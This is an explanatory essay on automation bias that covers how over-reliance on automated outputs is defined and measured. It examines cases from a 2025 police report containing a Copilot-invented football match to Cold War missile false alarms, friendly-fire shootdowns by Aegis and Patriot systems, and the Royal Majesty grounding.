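# Automation bias in elections, financial markets and military targeting

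## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants instead of looking for other evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe it as a fairly old phenomenon, known in aviation well before language models appeared, and cite later studies from medicine, recruitment, public administration and national security. Institutions such as banks, armies, police forces and election offices often rely on a person to notice errors in what software proposes before approving it, and automation bias is a reason to doubt that the person will.

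In a recent case in England, West Midlands Police advised against admitting fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a football match against the Birmingham club Aston Villa on 6 November 2025. In a written report for the 24 October meeting of the city's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the council on safety at sports grounds, the force stated that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, twice told a parliamentary committee that AI had played no part, the second time blaming a Google search for the error. He then apologised in a letter, quoted in The Independent's *Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, and admitted that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. According to the Home Affairs Committee's report on that parliamentary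 inquiry, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), evidence from the force suggests that nobody had authorised the use of Copilot.

The Safety Advisory Group decided on the ban on 16 October, eight days before it received the report with the invented match. That report was for a reconsideration of the ban after heavy public criticism. But the committee also found that a police letter sent before the ban, on 10 October, contained doubtful claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search.

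### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commission error | Acting on a wrong output | A driver follows a navigation app onto a road that no longer exists. |
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the system did not flag it | An editor overlooks "form" for "from" because the spell-checker left it unmarked. |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting a machine's advice although it is right or more reliable than the alternative | A shop manager sees a sales forecast miss once and goes back to her own, worse guesses. |
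| Decision-support system | Software that informs, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides | A program ranks loan applications and an officer signs off each loan. |
| Verification | Checking an output against evidence that does not come from the same system or the same data | A police analyst rings the force that would have covered the match. |
| Human in the loop | An arrangement in which a person must approve an action before it goes ahead | A large payment waits in a queue until a clerk releases it. |
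| False positive | A case that the system flags and should not have flagged | A spam filter bins a letter from the user's own bank. |
| Base rate | How common the thing sought is among all the cases examined | Ten forged cheques in 10,000 make a base rate of 0.1%. |
| Alarm fatigue | Ignoring warnings because most earlier ones were false or trivial | A nurse silences a monitor that has beeped for nothing all night. |

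Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) explain in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the two usual forms of automation bias are commission and omission errors. Verification here means checking an answer against a source independent of the system that gave it. Asking Copilot the same question again would not count, and neither would consulting a web page that had copied Copilot's answer.

Definitions of automation bias vary a little. The European Union's AI Act describes it as "automatically relying or over-relying" on an output, which Laux and Ruschemeier consider workable for lawyers but too simple for psychologists. Read literally, the phrase also covers someone who unthinkingly accepts the output of a system that is almost never wrong. Tying the term to accuracy avoids this, because relying heavily on a pocket calculator then need not count as bias.

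The definition of automation bias does not require AI. People can also too readily accept the outputs of radar warning software, accounting packages and programs that match names between two databases, and these systems belong in the comparison as long as nobody mislabels them as AI. In the British Post Office scandal, for example, a faulty accounting system showed shortfalls at local branches, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 of the people who ran them. Kahn and colleagues class the case as automation bias and state that the system was not AI. In their account, people accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence against them, even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

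### Why a bad outcome is not enough

To call a mistake automation bias, one has to show that the machine's output was wrong, that the person had access to contrary evidence, and that the person would have decided otherwise without the machine. A mistake made after a machine gives advice does not always qualify, because the person might have made the same mistake unaided or had no means of knowing better. For an omission error, the output is the absence of an alert.

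It is sometimes easy to tell whether an output was wrong, for example when it states that a football match took place. Other outputs have no agreed right answer, so nobody can establish that a reviewer trusted them too much. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. The maker of a screening program promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the program picks three women and four men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%. The employer's reviewer may still judge the list fair, because picking one more woman would have met the target and European discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios.

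The condition about contrary evidence distinguishes a careless person from an organisation that made care impossible. An analyst with thirty seconds and a single screen cannot check a claim, and the fault then lies with whoever arranged the work that way. In Birmingham, contrary evidence was easy to obtain. Hansard's *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban* (2026) records that Karen Bradley, who chairs the Home Affairs Committee, asked in the Commons why nobody had rung the Metropolitan Police about the supposed West Ham match. A call would quickly have exposed the error. The force also had official Dutch reports on the Amsterdam disorder, which described one Maccabi fan whom others threw into a canal, but it wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke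 (2026), listed eight such inaccuracies and found that some of the material had bypassed the force's own intelligence unit.

It is much harder to show that the police would have decided otherwise without Copilot. The force first planned to admit the visiting fans, then changed its mind after holding a video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October and reading the Dutch reports. Its oral briefings before the ban did not mention the West Ham match, although Cooke assumes that the inaccuracies in the later report were already in the commanders' minds. He and the Home Affairs Committee both attribute the failure to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing view. On that reading, Copilot supported a conclusion that the officers had already largely reached.

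The case for automation bias is fairly strong for the decision to put the West Ham sentence into the report, though it is weak for the ban. No fixture list contains the match, so it is difficult to see how anyone would have written the sentence without Copilot. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), may add to the evidence. In August 2026 it announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. It also said the briefing of 24 October had "underpinned" the ban, which is hard to reconcile with a decision taken on 16 October.

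Courts will face the same difficulty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because establishing a psychological bias usually takes many observations, and re-running a decision as an experiment is likely to cost too much. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could look at the instructions staff received or at time stamps for signs of inattention.

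### How experiments measure it

In a laboratory, experimenters can record what a person would have decided without the machine's advice. Participants, who may be soldiers or civilians, usually answer a question, see the advice and then answer again. Investigators of a real event, such as the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, have to reconstruct the unaided decision afterwards.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four results that this design can reveal:

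| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

Over-reliance in this table is a commission error for which the person's unaided decision was also recorded. Algorithm aversion would lead to incorrect self-reliance, though a person may also reject good advice for other reasons. The table omits cases in which the person's first answer already matched the advice, because agreement is not evidence of influence. If a radiologist and a program both classify a scan as clear, they may have independently read it correctly.

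Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main ways of measuring over-reliance, each used in about ten studies. The older method uses only the advice and the final answer, so a participant who was already wrong before receiving wrong advice counts as over-reliant. The newer method excludes that participant. Published rates of over-reliance may therefore measure different things. The review also found that 20 of the 22 studies recruited lay people or online crowd workers, often for tasks outside their expertise, which makes the results weak evidence about intelligence officers or traders.

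The answer-first design, in which people commit to an answer before seeing the machine's advice, probably skews the results, because they have already done the thinking that people skip when they defer to a machine. In most offices the machine's output comes first, so laboratory rates may understate how common automation bias is there.

Another approach compares the accuracy of a person working with a machine to that of the person alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this kind of work does not measure over-reliance itself. A team can beat the unaided person and still accept many wrong outputs if the machine is right often enough. The paper also points out that studies of AI-assisted decisions have mostly used systems that predict a single label, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". A design built around labels does not capture errors like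 Copilot's well, because that error was one false detail in a longer text.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found a contradiction in the standard approach. When a team does worse than the AI alone, researchers tend to conclude that people relied on the AI too little. Yet the same experiments often show that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which by the usual definition is relying on it too much. Their solution is to separate how often people follow the advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as

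γ = Pr(final decision = AI's advice | AI's advice ≠ person's own judgment),

that is, the probability that someone sides with the AI when the two disagree. The appropriate level is the one that an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information would show. Anyone above it over-relies and anyone below it under-relies.

A person can rely on a program the right amount but follow it on the wrong occasions. Suppose a person and a program disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, the program is right on 70 of them, and the case files always contain enough information to tell good advice from bad. An ideal judge would side with the program on those 70 questions and get all 100 right. Someone who also sided with the program 70 times, but chose those occasions at random, would be right on about 49 of the 70 questions the program got right and about 9 of the 30 it got wrong, for a score of about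 58. She would side with the program as often as the ideal judge did, but would accept about 21 wrong recommendations.

Guo and colleagues would say that she has no reliance loss and that her whole shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. They divide each loss by the most that combining person and machine could add, which here is 30 points, the gap between the ideal 100 and the 70 she would get by always following the program. Her discrimination loss is 42/30, or 1.4, and since her total loss exceeds 1, she would have done better to always follow the program. The two kinds of loss also have different remedies. People who misjudge how accurate a system is may only need its accuracy figures, while those who cannot pick out the bad advice may need better displays, stronger incentives or a procedure that makes them stop and think.

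### Counting wrong actions

An organisation that uses a system every day needs a rougher measure, and simple arithmetic provides one:

wrong actions = N × e × (1 − d)

N is the number of outputs, e is the share of them that is wrong, and d is the share of wrong outputs that people catch before acting. If 5% of 1,000 outputs are wrong, there are 50 errors. If staff catch 60% of those, they act on the other 20.

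The value of e is easy to underestimate when a system searches for something rare. If ten of 10,000 cases are genuine, a program that finds all ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 110 flags, of which about 100 are false. A seller could truthfully call the program 99% accurate, but e, the share of flags that are wrong, is about 91% for the person who reviews them.

Raising N with the same staff tends to lower d, because each output gets less attention. Suppose a team can check 600 outputs a day, chooses them at random and catches every error in the outputs it checks. With 1,000 outputs, d is 60%, as before. With 5,000 outputs, d falls to 12% and wrong actions rise from 20 to 220, an elevenfold increase for five times the volume. A team that checked the most doubtful or most costly outputs first would do better.

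The evidence for the effect of workload is weaker than the arithmetic. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload among the factors that researchers assume cause automation bias, and Kahn and colleagues write that workload and time pressure can worsen it or, in some circumstances, reduce it. Neither work quantifies the effect, so the fall in d has to be measured in each workplace.

A low d does not prove automation bias either, because d also counts errors that nobody had the time or means to catch. The formula also leaves out correct advice that people reject. A clerk who rejects all 1,000 outputs has a d of 100% and no wrong actions by this formula, although 950 of them were correct.

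## 1979–2003: False nuclear alarms and mistaken shootdowns

Between November 1979 and June 1980, American warning displays falsely showed Soviet missile attacks several times. Each time, staff recognised the error within minutes, before anyone took an irreversible step. Air-defence crews in 1988 and 2003 had less time and poorer means of checking, and they killed 293 people in three aircraft that posed no threat to them.

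### Two kinds of sensor

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, analysed data from missile-warning sensors at its post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. It sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland.

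Satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile as a solid object. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hart and Goldwater (1980) called this use of two different physical effects a critical feature of the design because it let staff cross-check ambiguous data.

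Suppose, to use invented numbers, that satellites and radars each give a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would then give false alarms in the same hour about once in a million hours, or roughly once a century. If two screens get their figures from one computer, its errors appear on both, so the second screen can't be used to check the first.

Duty officers could compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data without asking NORAD, because the satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent their data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC therefore had two displays of the same supposed attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD's computers.

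The four command posts had little time to compare their data. A missile from a Soviet silo needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine could take less. When the data looked ambiguous, the posts held a missile display conference. If the NORAD commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

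Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 on detections that might have threatened North America. Four cases went on to a threat assessment conference, and no missile attack conference had ever taken place. None of the 147 was an attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would have been right every time. Alarm fatigue starts this way, and the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter in June 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

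### November 1979: test data on live displays

On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display, showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979), a White House military aide, forwarded Brown's explanation, which was meant for the president. Brown conceded that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the missiles were not real.

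*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) reports that the data had the signature of an all-out attack and that the alarm did not look like a local fault because it appeared in more than one place. But NORAD's computers automatically passed their warnings to the other command posts, so the screens agreed because they were all showing the same error.

Within 60 seconds, officials at SAC and in the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The independent evidence came from the satellites and radars, which were working and had detected no launches or missiles. According to Brown, the threat assessment conference judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment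 that no attack was under way. The two figures may refer to different decisions.

In the meantime, ten fighters took off and the president's airborne command post left Andrews Air Force Base without him, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that US bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown's version is probably the better evidence, since he wrote within two weeks and had the military's records, although he also had a reason to reassure the president.

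According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation appeared on the regular warning display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers had been unable to reproduce the failure. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, which the Archive calls a distortion.

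Brown nevertheless assured Carter that the error could not recur, because a new rule barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data on two consecutive days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) attributes the first error, on 5 March, to a radar site still under test, where the computer treated a simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test. Before that test, the organisers had given users 72 hours' notice, switched on warning lights and opened a voice line between the posts. The staff recognised both errors at once, and no forces reacted.

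Those precautions helped people identify test data but did not keep it out of the live system. NORAD then built a separate test centre, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Programmers could test software there on computers not connected to the live displays.

### June 1980: a failed component

At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count soon jumped to 200. SAC staff rang NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, SAC had nonetheless ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

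Brown's timeline, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), shows that the false data was erratic. Six minutes after the first warning, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. The Pentagon's display stayed clear until the twelfth minute, when it began to show 200 missiles. It then showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons why the data had been disbelieved within minutes: no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and staff at different command posts were seeing different things. A military talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, also records that there were no detections by any sensor system and no reports from the radars that fed the command posts directly.

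SAC's crews started their engines because their instructions told them to do so at any indication of attack. Brown explained that SAC did this even when it knew the data to be ambiguous, since bombers on the ground might have only minutes to escape. Starting engines on a false warning does little harm, whereas waiting during a real attack could lead to the loss of the whole force. The duty controller acted on a wrong output, but the rule he followed did not require him to believe it.

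The rules also led to an unnecessary take-off. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Existing procedures required the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off when such a conference was called. The aircraft took off even though NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat. SAC ended its own alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

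The fault was in a communications processor that put NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to test the lines, with zeros for the number of attacking missiles. A failed 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screen got its data by another route, so its staff could not see the false figures they were sending.

On 6 June the false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Brown said a newly installed software check had failed to stop the fault from recurring. Hart and Goldwater add that NORAD had been running its system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. If both accounts are true, NORAD was looking for the error on a system still connected to SAC.

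NORAD then gave its staff a display of outgoing messages and stopped using blank attack warnings as line tests. SAC changed its instructions to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data coming directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Officers had previously made this comparison on their own judgement. GAO reported in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

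### How close the alarms came

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, gives a more alarming account in a memoir that the National Security Archive quotes. William Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew President Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and was convinced the United States had to retaliate. He asked Odom to confirm the launch and the targets. In a second call, Odom put the number at 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed no launches.

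The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the calls to November 1979. Kimball's essay, revised in 2020 after new documents were released, dates them to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour when that alarm began. But he still attributes the alarm to exercise software, which was the cause of the November alarm. The story comes from Gates's retelling of Brzezinski's recollection, so its exact figures may be unreliable. If the story is broadly right, Brzezinski, who reported directly to the president, had accepted that an attack was probably under way when duty officers already had grounds to dismiss the alarm.

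Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whom the National Security Archive cites, argues that officials drew too much comfort from these episodes. Had a false alarm coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis, commanders might have launched bombers or done worse. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands during a submarine exercise, and the projected path of one appeared to reach the United States. Had the chip failed that day, the sensors would also have detected missile launches.

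After staff had decided that the June data was false, there was "an air of confusion" while they searched for its source. Senators Hart and Goldwater also worried that the same people might not have recognised a real attack that began during the confusion.

### Stanislav Petrov, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) notes that relations with the West were very tense and that the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. The satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more.

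Petrov judged the warning false and did not pass it on as an attack. His main reason, according to Physics Today, was that an American first strike would have used a barrage of missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, and the computer had reported five. He also distrusted the new satellite technology. The ground radars showed nothing unusual, but they could not have detected incoming missiles until some minutes later.

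A standard rule of probability shows how much each reason was worth:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before it × Pr(what he saw | attack) / Pr(what he saw | no attack)

The odds of an attack were lower because a real first strike was unlikely to appear as only five missiles, and because an unreliable satellite system was more likely to display a false attack. The lack of radar detections barely changed those odds at first, since the radars would have detected nothing yet even if the attack were real. It became strong evidence against an attack only once the missiles should have been in view.

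Petrov therefore had to decide before the independent check was available. During the American alarms, officers could see within a minute that working satellites had detected nothing. Petrov's satellites were the source of the alarm, so he had to rely on his knowledge of how a war would probably begin.

Russia Matters reports that investigators traced the alarm to the satellite Cosmos 1382, which had picked up sunlight reflected from cloud tops. Programmers then rewrote the software to filter out such reflections. The satellites had correctly detected a source of infrared light, and the error was in classifying it as a rocket.

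Petrov's reasoning suited the equipment he had. Podvig (2002) concluded in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that the system could detect a massive attack but that its users could not rely on it for single launches. However, an officer who dismisses every warning of a small attack as a fault would also dismiss a real small attack, or the first few missiles of a larger one.

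Petrov was right about the alarm, but it is less certain that he prevented a war. His superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had passed the warning on. According to the encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov*, Russia's mission to the United Nations has claimed that retaliation required confirmation from several sources. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, and even if the rule existed, frightened leaders with only minutes left might not have followed it. One officer's decision also does not show how often others would do the same. Researchers later studied this using a simulated nuclear crisis.

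### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a system of radar and computers that tracks aircraft and guides missiles towards them. The airliner was on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used.

The US Navy's official inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony:

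| | What Aegis recorded | What members of the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing from take-off until the missiles struck | Descending as it approached the ship |
| Transponder reply | Mode 3, which civil and military aircraft both use | Mode 2, which only military aircraft use, with a code they linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Type of aircraft | None, since the radar does not determine type | F-14 |

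The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. Kahn and colleagues add that intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. The crew radioed warnings to the aircraft and got no reply. They could also have found that it was climbing by taking two altitude readings from a console a few seconds apart.

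Fogarty's report found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The wrong altitude reached him by word of mouth, from people who had misread or misreported the data on their screens. People sometimes cite the case as an example of blind trust in a computer, perhaps because the ship was one of the first to carry such an advanced system, but the tapes are evidence against that.

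Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as a case of bias against automation. They write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not seem to recognise this information. The first claim is overstated. Aegis recorded a climb and a transponder code consistent with an airliner, but it did not label the aircraft civilian, so someone had to draw that conclusion.

The crew's alleged rejection of a correct output would be algorithm aversion, but there is little sign that Rogers saw a steady climb on his screen and decided to disbelieve it. Sailors told him the aircraft was descending, and he believed them. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously, which is closer to the confirmation bias in the Birmingham case than to a considered distrust of machines.

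A sailor's report of a military transponder code does resemble automation bias. The tapes did not show that code coming from the airliner. The investigators thought he had probably left his equipment pointed at the airfield, where a military aircraft may have answered. If so, the reading was real, but he attributed it to the wrong aircraft. He could have discovered the mistake by interrogating the airliner again at its new position.

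The large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position but not its altitude. A smaller readout gave the altitude as a number without indicating whether it was rising or falling, which made checking harder than necessary. The inquiry recommended examining ways to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and studying further how stress affects crews.

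Kahn and colleagues describe how the Navy already had several qualified sailors share the work of identifying a radar track, even when Aegis could do it automatically. A Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might be malfunctioning and advised sending aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. If time was short and the contact did not reply correctly, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". That assumption protects the ship from attackers, but it puts friendly aircraft with broken transponders at risk of being shot down.

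### Patriot, 2003

The US Army's Patriot, a land-based air-defence system, has nearly the same functions as Aegis. According to Kahn and colleagues, both systems let operators identify aircraft themselves or leave it to software. Both also have a semi-automatic mode, in which the system picks out threats and a person orders the shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. The Army and Navy used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the ground that operators facing a ballistic missile would have very little time to decide.

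During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In a third incident, a pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss described a sequence of failures that began when Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software compared each track's speed and flight path with stored criteria, and the Tornado, which was descending towards the battery, met them. The criteria were broad because they covered missiles from around the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have.

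The friend-or-foe check should have caught the error. The battery's equipment sends a coded radio signal, and a working transponder in a friendly aircraft answers it, but the battery received no answer from the Tornado. The board thought the aircraft's transponder had probably failed without the crew's knowledge. The battery also lacked the codes for one of the modes it could have used.

The probability rule that applied to Petrov's radars also applies to friend-or-foe signals. A reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would find it hard to fake. The lack of a reply is weaker evidence that the aircraft is an enemy, because broken transponders and missing codes can also prevent one. The more often the equipment fails, the weaker that evidence is. A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that one of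 the main friend-or-foe modes had performed poorly. The lack of a reply therefore could not safely confirm what the software had concluded.

The crew had about a minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their battery lacked its full communications equipment, so they could not see headquarters' wider picture of friendly aircraft. They were fully trained, but the training had focused on recognising generic threats and had done little to prepare them for false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

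The F/A-18 shootdown is less clear. The battery mistook the plane for a ballistic missile, so the error again began with misclassification. The pressure to act was at least as great, because the Army preferred automatic operation when time was short, and time was shortest against ballistic missiles.

Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. They cite research describing operators who were nominally in control but trusted the system uncritically. Critics blamed the Army's training for emphasizing "rote drills" over judgement, and one researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is in effect fully automatic. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it.

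The Tornado case meets two of the three conditions for automation bias fairly well. The software wrongly classified a returning aircraft as a missile, and the crew would have been very unlikely to fire otherwise. The third condition, which concerns contrary evidence, is less clearly met. Headquarters had information that could have helped, but the crew could not get it, and the one check they had seemed to support the classification. They relied on Patriot more than was warranted, but a more sceptical crew could have done little except wait and risk being hit.

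Much of the responsibility therefore lay with the organisation. The Defense Science Board found a chain of human and mechanical failures, and judged Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software poorly suited to the war. The system was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which automatic fire makes sense. In Iraq the enemy launched few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past dozens of Patriot batteries. With so many flights, even a system that very rarely misclassified aircraft would eventually show a crew a friendly one as a target.

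The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control over the system's major actions, repairing the friend-or-foe equipment and improving the exchange of information between units. The British inquiry called for a review of the classification criteria, the rules for firing and the crews' training. These recommendations complement each other, because an extra approval step helps little if the approver sees only the software's conclusions. The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomous weapons seven years later, in 2012.

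### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. The jet was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman after Houthi forces in Yemen attacked the carrier's group with missiles and drones. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an anti-ship missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 but missed.

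The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. It faulted the captain's decision to fire, given all the information available to him. It found that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team in the combat centre had failed to correct it. The cruiser had also trained too little with the rest of the carrier group, and its identification equipment had problems.

Unreliable identification equipment, a crew's incomplete picture of friendly aircraft and gaps in training were also among the findings in 2003. The Patriot recommendations were addressed mainly to the Army, but the Navy had its own warning in the Vincennes shootdown. The Navy's practice of involving several sailors in each identification did not help, because a second person is a useful check only if they have different information and are willing to contradict the captain.

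## 1995–2018: Transport accidents and the first experiments

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was. They had about 34 hours to find the error, compared with about a minute for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The weather was clear, and several working instruments could have shown the officers their position.

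### The Royal Majesty

The *Royal Majesty* was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston when it ran aground. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in detail in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the source of much of what people know about automation bias at sea.

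An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a satellite (GPS) receiver. About an hour after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. This method cannot detect wind or current pushing a ship sideways. An east-northeasterly wind was pushing the ship off its track, and the error reached 17 miles over 34 hours, or about half a mile an hour, which was too slow for anyone on the bridge to feel.

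The receiver gave two warnings, a one-second chirp and then the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high in a chart room behind the main console. It also had a switch for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver also marked the data it sent to the autopilot as invalid. The autopilot's maker, STN Atlas, had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark, because its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blank fields or stop sending. So the map on the console kept showing the ship on its planned track.

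The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a warning if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both devices were using the same compass and speed log. Their positions matched almost exactly, so the alarm did not sound even though both were wrong.

The officers had some reason to trust that silence. When buildings or the ship's own structure had blocked the satellite signal on earlier voyages, the alarm had usually gone off and the map had jumped about. The officers had come to wait for the alarm, which was the backup, and no longer looked at the letters on the receiver, which were the main sign of a fault. The NTSB calls this a "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry.

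They did follow a checking routine. Every hour the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart, as the master required. But he took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart and the console agreed for the same reason that the command posts' screens had agreed in November 1979. Evidence from other sources was available throughout the last evening:

| Independent evidence | What the officers did with it |
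|---|---|
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system using stations on land | They treated it as a spare and did not compare it regularly with the GPS |
| Depth of water under the ship | They left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting, instead of three metres |
| The buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes | The chief officer took the radar echo of a different buoy for it and did not confirm it by eye |
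| The next buoy in the lanes | The second officer never saw it, but told the master that he had |
| Lights and discoloured water that lookouts reported | The second officer acknowledged the reports and took no action |

The NTSB estimated that a correctly set depth alarm might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 5 and 6 p.m. and found the two positions about a mile apart. But if the ship had drifted steadily, they should have been about 14 miles apart by then, and the investigators concluded that nobody had been deliberately comparing them.

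The second officer said he had reported seeing the buoy, though he had not seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His only explanation for its absence was that the radar had failed to pick it up. His false report removed the master's best chance of finding the error.

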